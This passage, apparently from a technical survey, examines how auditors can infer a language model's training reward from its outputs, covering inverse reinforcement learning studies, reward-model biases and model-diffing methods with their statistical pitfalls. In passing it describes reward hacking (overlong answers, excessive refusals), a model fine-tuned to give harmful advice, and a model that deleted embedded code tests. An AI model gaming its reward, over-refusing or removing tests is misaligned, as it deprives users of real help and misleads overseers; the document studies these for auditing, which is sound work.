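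The remedy works only if the auditor measures the right feature. Suppose the reward in the example favours only complete answers, rather than long ones, and that 80% of bulleted answers are complete, compared with 20% of the others. Length is unrelated to either completeness or bullets. Training then raises the share of bulleted answers from 20% to 38% among both long and short answers. An auditor who controlled for length would wrongly conclude that the reward favours bullets themselves. The auditor could have measured completeness from the text, but the same error could arise from any feature that nobody has thought of. Known reward-model biases already include a preference for the writing style of particular language models, which few auditors would think to control for.

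The remedy also requires some answers that have one feature without the other. If the reference model never wrote a short answer with bullets or a long one without them, a bonus for bullets and a bonus for length would predict the same outputs.

### What varied prompts and extra models can add

Amin and Singh responded to Ng and Russell by proposing to observe the agent in more than one environment. They distinguish representational unidentifiability, which concerns only the reward's units and zero point, from experimental unidentifiability, where rewards that differ by more than a change of units or zero point all fit the behaviour seen so far. They argue that the representational kind is superficial and that a good choice of environments can remove the experimental kind.

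One of their examples is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square *x*. There may be a reward only at *x*, or also a smaller one at square *y*, which lies on the way. The experimenter then moves the walls so that *x* is 11 steps away and *y* only 4. If the agent now goes to *y*, then *y* has a reward, and the distances indicate how it compares with the reward at *x*. If the experimenter can design any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, where the largest reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of the square it got most wrong by more than 5 points on average.

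An auditor can vary the prompts to separate features that usually occur together. For example, asking both the trained policy and the reference model for answers of under 50 words removes most of the variation in length. If the trained policy still uses bullets more often, length doesn't explain the difference. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) formalizes this idea for reward models. Under its assumptions, one can separate the features that determine the reward from those that merely accompany them if the data come from environments that alter only the accompanying features.

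However, a new prompt isn't quite equivalent to a new maze, because the agent in the maze works out the best route afresh each time the walls move, whereas a chatbot applies habits it learned from its training prompts. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) proves that two policies can both earn the highest possible reward on every prompt format used in training and still earn different rewards on a format left out of training. Answers to unusual prompts may therefore reflect how the network happened to generalise more than what the reward favoured. Varied prompts are most useful when they resemble those the developer probably trained on.

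A closer equivalent of the new maze is a second model trained on the same reward from a different starting point. Suppose the hidden feature is again completeness, but the second reference model's bulleted answers are no more complete than its plain ones. Training on the same reward would leave this model's bullet rate at 20%. The auditor would calculate a bullet bonus of 0.92β from one pair of models and zero from the other, and would know that something other than bullets was being rewarded without having measured completeness. The second reference model might also produce behaviours that the first never did, which would reveal preferences that the first pair's outputs could not show. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows that adding demonstrators, even imperfect ones, steadily shrinks the set of rewards that fit.

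Outsiders seldom know which models were trained on the same reward, and a developer's models often share example answers and training code as well. If the same unknown process shaped two models, their agreement is weak evidence of what that process was. Comparing more models also doesn't reveal the constant added to the reward for each prompt. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a single overall constant, but their condition requires actions that affect later states, and single-turn answers don't affect later states.

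| What the auditor doesn't know | More answers from the same two models | More models trained on the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a small change in a habit is real | Settle it | Help |
| Which of two measured features the reward favours | Settle it if each sometimes occurs without the other | Help if the features go together less often in the new models |
| Whether an unmeasured feature explains the change | No help | Can expose it |
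| Preferences about behaviour the reference model never produces | No help | Help if another reference model produces it |
| The strength of the KL penalty, β | No help | No help, unless the auditor knows one model's β |
| The constant for each prompt | No help | No help |
| How well training optimised the reward | No help | Little help if all the models had the same training |

More answers can make a mistaken conclusion look more certain. In the length example, an auditor who ignored length and collected 1,000 answers from each model would estimate the bonus for bullets at between about 0.72β and 1.12β, with 95% confidence. With 100,000 answers from each, the range would narrow to between 0.90β and 0.94β, although the true value is zero. A method that reports a range of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate, such as the one in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues,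 2025), can be wrong in the same way if its list of features leaves out the one that mattered.

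## How well has inverse reinforcement learning recovered rewards from language models?

In one of the most successful tests so far, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produced rewards that matched the true ones on about 86% of choices between two answers. But the researchers could sample from the exact model that training had started from, which outsiders can't do with a closed chatbot. They also didn't check whether the method would find a strange preference, such as one for triple spaces.

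To test inverse reinforcement learning, researchers train a language model with a reward they already know, infer a reward from the model's answers, and compare the two.

### Learning a toxicity score from sorted pairs

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt with two small Pythia models, which have 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both with RLHF, using a toxicity classifier to give less toxic text a higher reward.

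Their method, maximum-margin IRL, looks for a reward that puts the trained policy's answers ahead of other answers by a clear margin. They started from the reference model's internal representation of a text, which is a long list of numbers, and learned a weight for each number. For a desirable text $o^+$ and an undesirable text $o^-$, let $x = \hat R(o^+) - \hat R(o^-)$ be the gap between their scores. Training tries to reduce a loss that counts wrongly ordered pairs double:

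$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max(-x,\, -2x)$$

Scoring the desirable text 3 points higher than the other gives a loss of −3, and scoring it 3 points lower gives a loss of 6. The formula doesn't link the size of the gap to how far training shifted the odds of an answer, so the method can suggest which texts the reward favoured but not how strongly.

Joselowitz and colleagues made the task much easier than a real audit by pairing non-toxic text with toxic text. Normally the two models' answers overlap, because the reference model often writes something harmless and the trained policy sometimes writes something toxic. For the main experiment, they describe a pool of 1,500 sentences, half of them toxic, from the labelled Jigsaw dataset. They call this learning from perfect demonstrations, and it is close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier.

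The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the true reward model. But an auditor wants a copy of the reward model, including its mistakes, and on 500 test sentences the larger model's recovered reward agreed with the true reward model only 72% of the time. Only the recovered reward was right on 14.6% of the sentences, and only the true one was right on 13.4%. The recovered reward had learned about toxicity, which the classifier used to train the model measured imperfectly.

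Even the 72% is less impressive than it looks. In another run, the recovered reward called every test sentence non-toxic, and it still agreed with the true reward model 64.2% of the time. (The breakdown of errors in the paper's appendix also implies lower accuracy than the main text reports, about 75% and 85%.)

The run that classified everything as non-toxic failed because RLHF had barely changed the model. Its text was about as toxic after RLHF as before, so IRL had almost no contrast to learn from. A run on the larger model failed in a similar way, and its recovered reward identified only 18% of toxic sentences. If an auditor finds no clear reward, the cause may therefore be weak training rather than a reward with no preferences.

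The recovered rewards were also more sensitive to wording than the true reward. When the researchers paraphrased a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia article, the true reward rose from 5.21 to 5.28, while the smaller model's recovered reward fell from 14.29 to 6.62 and the larger model's fell from 18.28 to 7.75. The scales aren't comparable, but an auditor who saw a score fall by more than half when the meaning stayed the same could easily report a stylistic preference that the developer's reward didn't have.

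Training the smaller model's reward took 60 passes and produced 60 candidate rewards. Eight of them classified toxic text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because practitioners can pick the candidate that suits their task. It is less helpful for finding out whether the developer's reward mainly penalised toxic sentences or rewarded harmless ones.

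### Estimating a range of rewards

Several of the same researchers went on to develop *The Alignment Auditor*, a framework for estimating how plausible each possible reward is, given the outputs. Bou and colleagues tested it on seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, mainly using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. For each prompt, they collected a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained policy and one from the reference model. The method allows for pairs in which the trained policy's continuation is worse.

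The reward is again a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal representation, $R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ stands for those numbers and $\theta$ for the weights. The calculation needs two ingredients. The prior describes what the auditor believes before seeing any data, which here is that each weight follows a bell curve centred on zero. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed pairs if a particular set of weights were correct, and Bou and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula for it:

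$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\, \theta^\top [\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\big)$$

Here $o^+$ is the trained policy's continuation, $o^-$ is the reference model's, and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood to give the posterior, the updated distribution over weights. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so the method approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight.

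For example, suppose only two rewards are possible: one has no penalty for insults, and the other subtracts 2 points for an insult. The auditor starts by giving each a 50% chance of being correct. In the first pair, the reference model's text contains an insult and the trained policy's doesn't. With α = 1, this outcome has a probability of 0.5 under the first reward and σ(2), or 0.88, under the second. The chance that the second reward is correct therefore rises to 64%. After five such pairs, it is 94%.

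Suppose the true reward penalised capital letters, which happened to accompany every one of those insults. The auditor would still reach 94% after the same five pairs, because the calculation assigns probability only to the rewards it started with.

Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They treat the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that they are reducing the ambiguity of the reward. It does reduce ambiguity among weighted sums of the chosen features, but almost any data would narrow the distribution. With a single feature, each pair adds approximately

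$$\alpha^2\, p\,(1-p)\,(\Delta\phi)^2$$

to the precision of the estimate, which is one divided by its variance. Here $p$ is the probability that the current estimate gives to the observed outcome, and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two texts on that feature. The expression has the same value whichever text came from the trained policy. An auditor who labelled 1,000 pairs by tossing a coin, with α = 1 and each pair differing by one unit, would see the standard deviation of the weight fall from 1 to about 0.06. The distribution would be narrow and centred near zero, and it would contain no information about the reward.

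The large figures reported for narrowing can also exaggerate how much each weight's uncertainty fell. Bou and colleagues measure narrowing with the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it was −196 with single-round inference and −897 with sequential updating, while accuracy stayed similar. This difference means that the volume of plausible rewards shrank by a factor of about $e^{350}$, but the typical standard deviation shrank by only about 16%, because there are 2,048 weights, one for each number in the model's internal representation. Exact Bayesian updating also gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in portions or all at once, so the difference must come from extra data or from the approximation.

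To look for shortcuts, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and found that the recovered reward became less certain. Across texts, the variance of the inferred reward had a 0.989 correlation with the distance between a text's features and the training data. Much of that correlation is built in, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their average. The probe is good at flagging unfamiliar text, but a shortcut that runs through the training pairs, like the capital letters above, would look familiar, so the method would show low uncertainty about it.

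The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic text by 1.3 standard deviations for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 1.8 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Like the accuracy figures of Joselowitz and colleagues, these numbers measure how well the reward tracks toxicity, which may differ from how well it tracks the classifier.

Bou and colleagues also tried a broader target, a reward model for helpfulness. The recovered reward scored the trained policy's answer above the reference model's in 72.5% of pairs for the smaller Llama model and 72.9% for the larger. These scores could come from an excellent reconstruction or a mediocre one, because even a perfect copy of the reward wouldn't reach 100%. If a reward favoured only bullets, and training raised them from 20% of answers to 60%, an auditor who knew this exactly would pick out the trained policy's answer in only 70% of pairs,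 guessing when both answers had bullets or neither did. The auditor would be wrong when a guess failed or when only the reference model's answer had bullets.

### Picking the trained policy's answer out of a line-up

The study by Beigi and colleagues is the most informative of the three because it compares recovered rewards directly with general-purpose reward models. Their method, contrastive IRL, groups one answer from the trained policy with four answers from the reference model to the same prompt. A network scores all five and is trained to give the trained policy's answer the highest score.

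The scores approximate the implicit reward because of a cancellation. The probability that answer $y_i$ is the one from the trained policy is proportional to the trained policy's probability of writing it, multiplied by the reference model's probability of writing the other four. Dividing by the reference model's probability of writing all five leaves only the ratio for $y_i$. With the reward measured in units of β, this gives

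$$P(i \mid y_0, \dots, y_4) = \frac{e^{R(x, y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{R(x, y_j)}}$$

In the bullet example, training made bulleted answers three times as probable and plain ones half as probable. In a line-up of one bulleted answer and four plain ones, the probability that the bulleted answer came from the trained policy is 3 / (3 + 4 × 0.5), or 60%. When the line-up has only one answer from the reference model, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry likelihood that Bou and colleagues use.

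Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B against each of five known reward models, then recovered a reward from each trained policy. The table gives the results. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two scores put all the answers in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Same choice between two answers | Overlap between top-scoring 10% |
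|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, but only one of the five reached that level. Several distances between policies in the appendix also differ by a factor of ten between the text and the tables.

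These are still good results for a method that sees no reward scores. They are much better than the 72% agreement in the toxicity study, even though the task was harder and nobody had sorted the pairs. The overlap among top-scoring answers is especially high. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, the overlap would be only about 70%. Agreement at the top matters because a policy that exploits its reward model ends up producing top-scoring answers.

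The recovered reward still chooses differently on about one pair in seven, and the averages don't show what those pairs have in common. Correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 leave between 21% and 34% of the variation in ranking unexplained. Fein and colleagues found that preferences for particular language models' writing styles accounted for 4–16% of the variation, so a reconstruction this accurate could miss them entirely. A preference for triple spaces would hardly affect the correlation, since almost no test answers contain them.

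The study also lacks a useful control, which would be to compare the reward recovered from the Ultra-RM policy with the other four reward models. Reward models that favour broadly good answers tend to agree with one another, so a generic measure of quality might also have correlated well with all five. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of the agreement was specific to Ultra-RM, or how far the method recovered the peculiarities that an auditor is looking for.

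The method needs a large but feasible amount of text. The correlation for Ultra-RM rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and was no higher with 100,000. Using four answers from the reference model instead of one raised the correlation from 0.86 to 0.89.

A recovered reward is a neural network, so the auditor still has to find out what it rewards. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the network's last layer before the score. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that layer, so it also splits into contributions from the autoencoder's features. An auditor can then see how much each feature raised or lowered an answer's score.

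One method for finding the features behind reward hacking uses 100 to 500 examples of answers already known to be hacked. It flags features that raise the reward on these examples and whose average contribution there is at least two standard deviations above normal. For a policy that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features: eight for wordy elaboration, six for restatement, five for needless caveats and three for padding with lists. For a policy that refused too often, it flagged 19 features, including some for stock refusals and safety phrases.

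Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled examples limit what this step can discover. Someone investigating the goblin metaphors would have needed to notice them and collect examples first, and those examples would already support the claim that the model had this habit. The feature breakdown could then have added evidence that a reward favoured the metaphors. An auditor without examples could still read through the largest features, but would have to judge which were faults without the method's help.

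*Learning from Failures* (2025) modifies IRL by training a separate part of the reward network, with a stricter loss, on pairs that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. One way of identifying these pairs compares the reward with true labels, which an outsider doesn't have. The other uses only small gaps between scores. But a small gap is correct when the developer's reward rates two answers equally, and training the network to widen it could introduce a false preference.

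### Training a new model on the recovered reward

In all three studies, the researchers also trained a fresh copy of the reference model against the recovered reward and checked whether it resembled the original trained policy. An auditor with the reference model's weights could run this retraining test without seeing the true reward.

In the 70-million-parameter model of Joselowitz and colleagues, the measured probability of toxic output was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after training on the true reward, and 6.2% after training on the recovered reward. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The larger model's close match is weak evidence that the reward was recovered well, because training on the true reward had lowered the probability by only 1.5 points, and repeated runs varied by almost as much.

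Bou and colleagues found that training a new policy on a recovered reward can expose faults that the reward's accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't reveal. When they trained a policy on the reward from their first round, its output no longer contained toxic words but stopped making sense. One continuation read only "Edit. And". The policy produced text that the recovered reward scored highly but that neither original model would have written. Policies trained on rewards from the second round onwards wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. Some of their text drifted off topic, and one crude post about women getting back at men turned into praise for a charity that helps girls find jobs.

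Beigi and colleagues compared contrastive IRL with two simpler ways of copying a policy. The first, imitation learning, fine-tunes the reference model on the trained policy's answers. For the second, Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO), they treated each answer from the trained policy as preferred to one from the reference model. GPT-4 judged which policy's answers were better.

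| Policy | KL divergence from the trained policy | Average true reward | Win rate against the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation learning | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Contrastive IRL | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Trained policy itself | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Retraining on the recovered reward regained 94% of the improvement in true reward, and the judge could hardly tell the two policies apart. Beigi and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the recovered reward is functionally equivalent to the true one. The KL divergences, presumably averages per token, are less favourable. They are all small, but even the untrained reference model is only 0.046 from the trained policy, and retraining closed about half of that distance. The new policy earns nearly the same reward but writes somewhat differently, which may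 reflect remaining differences between the recovered reward and the true one.

DPO did better on every measure without building a separate reward network. A method can therefore pass the retraining test by copying behaviour well, even if it doesn't isolate what the reward favoured. For example, bullets might have become more common only because complete answers did. If so, a recovered reward that favoured both bullets and completeness might still produce much the same policy when used to retrain the same starting model.

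In all three studies, the retrained policies started from the same checkpoint as the original. Retraining from a different model, in which bullets and completeness weren't correlated, would reveal more.

### Working without the reference model

The results above all depend on sampling from the reference model. If an outsider substitutes another model, the recovered reward also absorbs the differences between the two models. In contrastive IRL, the network could score very well in the line-up just by detecting another developer's style. None of the three studies measured how much accuracy falls with a mismatched reference model, although most outsiders would have to use one.

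With more access, researchers can recover a readable account of the reward. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use the reward scores themselves and a series of checkpoints saved during training. Their method builds up a list of objectives in plain language, one at a time:

1. It finds prompts where the current list explains the reward scores worst.
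2. A language model reads answers to those prompts from successive checkpoints and proposes objectives that might account for the change.
3. The method selects the proposal that most reduces the unexplained part of the reward.
4. It keeps that objective only if AI judges can score it consistently from its description and if it changes predictably over the course of training.

The final weighted list captured more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models. In a case study on safety training, it revealed that the policy was becoming more willing to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. The 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the agreement rates of Beigi and colleagues. The method also tests each proposed objective against real reward scores, which an outsider with only two sets of answers can't do.

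Researchers who study closed models have had to aim for something more limited. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model of polite speech from psychology. In one of their scenarios, a speaker privately rates a friend's cake at between one and five stars, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The psychological model assumes that the probability of a remark $u$ grows exponentially with

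$$\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The three utilities measure how informative the remark is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance between the two that the speaker wants to project. Fitting the formula to a model's choices gives the three weights. The method needs only multiple-choice answers, so it worked on commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The versions that reason before answering had a higher weight on information than on the listener's feelings. Instructions to be kind or informative shifted the weights as expected, though more sharply than in people.

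These weights describe the finished model, and Murthy and colleagues' experiments with open models suggest that much of what the weights capture didn't come from preference training. They trained eight policies, one for each combination of two starting models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, but the choice of starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback or the method did. If an auditor fitted such weights to a closed chatbot and attributed them to its reward model, the weights could instead reflect the chatbot's pretraining.

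Economists' methods have the same limit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences from its repeated choices between pairs of options. It uses 400 menus designed to make the choices as informative as possible, and also shows each one in mirrored form to correct for position. For leading closed models, it uses only the sampled choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how likely various outcomes are and what it would decide, then calculate how heavily it must weigh each kind of error to decide that way. They can estimate only relative weights, just as an auditor who doesn't know β can estimate only relative bonuses.

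The table compares what each approach requires.

| Approach | What it requires | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Text from before and after training, sorted by toxicity | A score that tracks toxicity |
| Bou and colleagues | Paired answers from the trained policy and the reference model | A range of rewards built from chosen features |
| Beigi and colleagues | The same, plus 100–500 labelled examples to find hacking | A reward network and its features |
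| Chen and colleagues | Reward scores and training checkpoints | A weighted list of objectives in plain language |
| Murthy and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers from the finished model | Weights on three preset goals |

Only the last of these works on an ordinary closed chatbot, and its three goals leave no room for lists, goblins or triple spaces.

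## What can be learned by comparing the outputs of two models?

Comparing two models' answers can reveal habits that nobody had thought to look for, and the auditor only needs to be able to send prompts. The result is a list of habit claims, such as "model A uses more tables", each with a measure of how reliably it holds. Whether a habit claim is also evidence about a reward depends mostly on which two models the auditor compared.

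Researchers call this search for differences model diffing. Some methods compare the models' internal activity, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does, but outsiders can't observe that activity in a closed chatbot. Methods that work from text alone use either a language model or a sparse autoencoder to find the differences.

### Describing differences with a language model

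The language-model approach comes from *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which defines a "vibe" as an axis along which two answers can differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes axes. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair lies further along each axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. An axis is kept if the judges agree well enough and the answers from one of the compared models usually lie further along it. GPT-4o then looks for more axes in the pairs whose answers the kept axes fail to distinguish.

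On conversations from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), the system found that Llama-3-70B used more formatting, humour and examples than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and commented less on ethics. The system's axes identified which model had written an answer about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a ready-made list of ten axes. But they predicted which answer users preferred only about 61% of the time, no better than the ready-made list. A trait can therefore distinguish one model from another without much affecting the votes that might be used to train a reward model.

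Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, revised the pipeline:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both answers to a prompt and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
2. The pipeline replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" describe the same kind of difference. It converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones.
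3. Gemini summarises each group as one testable sentence.
4. The sentence is about whichever model most of the group's descriptions named. The pipeline discards the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.
5. A judge tests the surviving sentences on new prompts.

### Reading both models' answers with a third model

Sparse autoencoders usually break down the internal activity of the model under study into features. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) instead gives the compared models' answers to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and applies an autoencoder to the reader's activity. The features therefore describe the text, whichever model wrote it, and each has a label, such as "mentions of dogs". The method calculates the share of each model's answers in which a feature appears, picks the features whose shares differ most between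 the models, and has a language model turn them into sentences.

Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare Grok-4 with nine rivals on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than its rivals and invited further interaction 46 points more often. For example, when a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket, Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket. The method cost between a half and an eighth as much as having a language model compare the answers directly, partly because it can reuse each reading in later comparisons.

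The autoencoder had 65,536 features, but only about 61,500 came with labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Goodfire, the company that released it, had removed many features related to harmful content. An auditor using the autoencoder to look for harmful habits could therefore miss some of them.

Kempf and colleagues adapted this method too. They give their reader the prompt as well as the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

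### What the two methods found

Kempf and colleagues compared the methods on three pairs of models. They generated sentences from 1,000 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested them on 500 others. For each sentence and test prompt, a judge saw both answers in random order, without knowing which model the sentence was about. It chose the answer that showed the behaviour more strongly, or neither. If the judge picked the expected model $R$ times and the other model $W$ times in $n$ prompts, then

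$$\text{frequency} = \frac{R + W}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{R}{R + W}$$

Earlier work had combined the two into a single score, equivalent to $(R - W)/n$. A behaviour scores 0.1 if it appears in 10% of pairs and always comes from the expected model, but also if the judge finds it in every pair and attributes it to the expected model only 55% of the time.

The first pair was Qwen2.5-7B and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The second was Gemma 2 9B and a copy fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The third was the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview.

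| Model | What it does more | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice as a simple solution | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% |
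| Fine-tuned Gemma | States made-up information confidently | Language model | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini preview | Uses tables | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview | Uses the characters that draw tables | Autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini preview | Uses headings and distinct sections | Language model | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The harmful-advice finding shows why frequency and accuracy need to be separate. Its frequency is only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts, so the combined score would rank it near the bottom, although it is the most important finding in the table. All 17 verdicts were correct, but with so few, the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%.

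Google hadn't documented the changes between the Gemini versions, and Kempf and colleagues confirmed two of them by counting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The autoencoder method identified the extra mathematical notation directly, whereas the language-model method's results only implied it, by including the finding that the stable version used less advanced formatting. But only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

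Overall, the methods were about equally accurate, but the language-model sentences were more abstract. Three language models rated how interesting each finding was, and gave the increase in tables 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score. An auditor of reward models shouldn't filter findings by how interesting they seem, because formatting is among the best-documented reward-model preferences, and a preference for triple spaces would probably seem even less interesting.

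### How many of the sentences are true?

A language model asked to find differences between two models' outputs will usually report some, whether or not they are real. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of AI agent that look for patterns in a model's behaviour and report them without statistical tests. One task was to find the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Between 40% and 100% of the patterns the agents reported were false. These agents studied one model at a time, but comparing two models carries the same risk.

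Testing each sentence separately isn't enough. Suppose an auditor tests 100 sentences, 10 of them true, and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On average, the tests will confirm 8 true sentences and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the confirmed sentences will be false.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use the standard remedy, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the sentences by p-value, which is the probability of evidence at least this strong if there were no difference. With $K$ sentences, it accepts the $k$ with the smallest p-values, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

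$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{K}$$

Here $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value. With 135 sentences, a single finding needs a p-value below about 0.0004, but if 100 pass together, the largest of their p-values only has to be below about 0.037. The procedure is meant to keep the expected share of false findings below 5%.

When Pope and colleagues used hidden instructions to give a model one of 36 personas, their pipeline identified the persona in every run, even from prompts on other subjects. But this kind of control can also reduce the number of true discoveries. When Madras and colleagues applied a related procedure to the agents' findings, the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of prompts. Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by basing the standard of evidence on the number of patterns actually tested, instead of a maximum fixed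 in advance.

Even a confirmed sentence may be only partly true. In the pipeline of Pope and colleagues, a sentence passes if it helps another language model tell which of the two models wrote an answer, and a single clause may provide all of that help. For example, one of Kempf and colleagues' autoencoder sentences was that the fine-tuned Qwen used more words like "as" and "or" in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. It was 91.1% accurate, but probably because of the part about harmful actions. An auditor who read it literally might conclude that training had favoured the word "or". *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) applies a more demanding test to descriptions of small classifiers by checking whether a reader can use them to predict one model's outputs from the other's.

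### Why the prompts decide what can be found

Neither method revealed that the fine-tuned Gemma assumed its user was a woman. The training had worked, since the model showed this assumption when Kempf and colleagues asked it questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But people rarely ask chatbots questions like that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring out the assumption.

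Kempf and colleagues then collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, and the two models didn't differ significantly. A larger set of 513 promising prompts, selected from almost 20,000, gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent. It treated "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as general advice in a nearly identical one. A few questions about clothes would probably have been more useful than thousands of additional ordinary prompts.

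Pope and colleagues saw the same dependence on prompts in a version of Llama 2 that had been trained to forget Harry Potter. They compared it with the original model on 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, and found no differences that they could confirm. On 50 groups of prompts that asked the models to continue passages, mostly about particular people and things, they confirmed an average of 10 differences. The altered model left blanks, gave vaguer answers and got more facts wrong. An auditor who used only the first set of prompts could have reported that the training had no side effects.

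Coding habits are just as easy to miss. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gave Claude models Python code with small tests embedded in its documentation. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. General conversation wouldn't have revealed either change. Jiang and colleagues found a more obscure habit by searching the training data of Tulu 3, an open model that wrote "I hope it is correct" in response to maths prompts in a particular format. Outsiders usually don't have access to a model's training data.

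An auditor interested in rewards can use the catalogue of known reward-model biases to choose prompts. These should include requests for how-to guides, which brought out the Skywork model's bonus for lists, as well as questions about made-up events and questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Such prompts test for suspected biases, while a broad sample like WildChat can reveal unexpected habits. Even with a broad sample, an auditor would have needed luck to find the goblins, because they appeared far less often when the Nerdy personality wasn't selected.

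An auditor who has token probabilities doesn't have to wait for a model to produce a behaviour. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) gives two models the same existing text and compares the probabilities they assign to each word. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to find the contexts in which the models differ, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. The method needs the probabilities of words the model didn't choose itself, which an ordinary chatbot's answers don't include.

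But more access doesn't guarantee more insight. Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that finds the tokens on which the two Gemini versions disagree most. It mainly turned up differences in formatting, such as whether an equation begins with one dollar sign or two.

### Choosing the model to compare with

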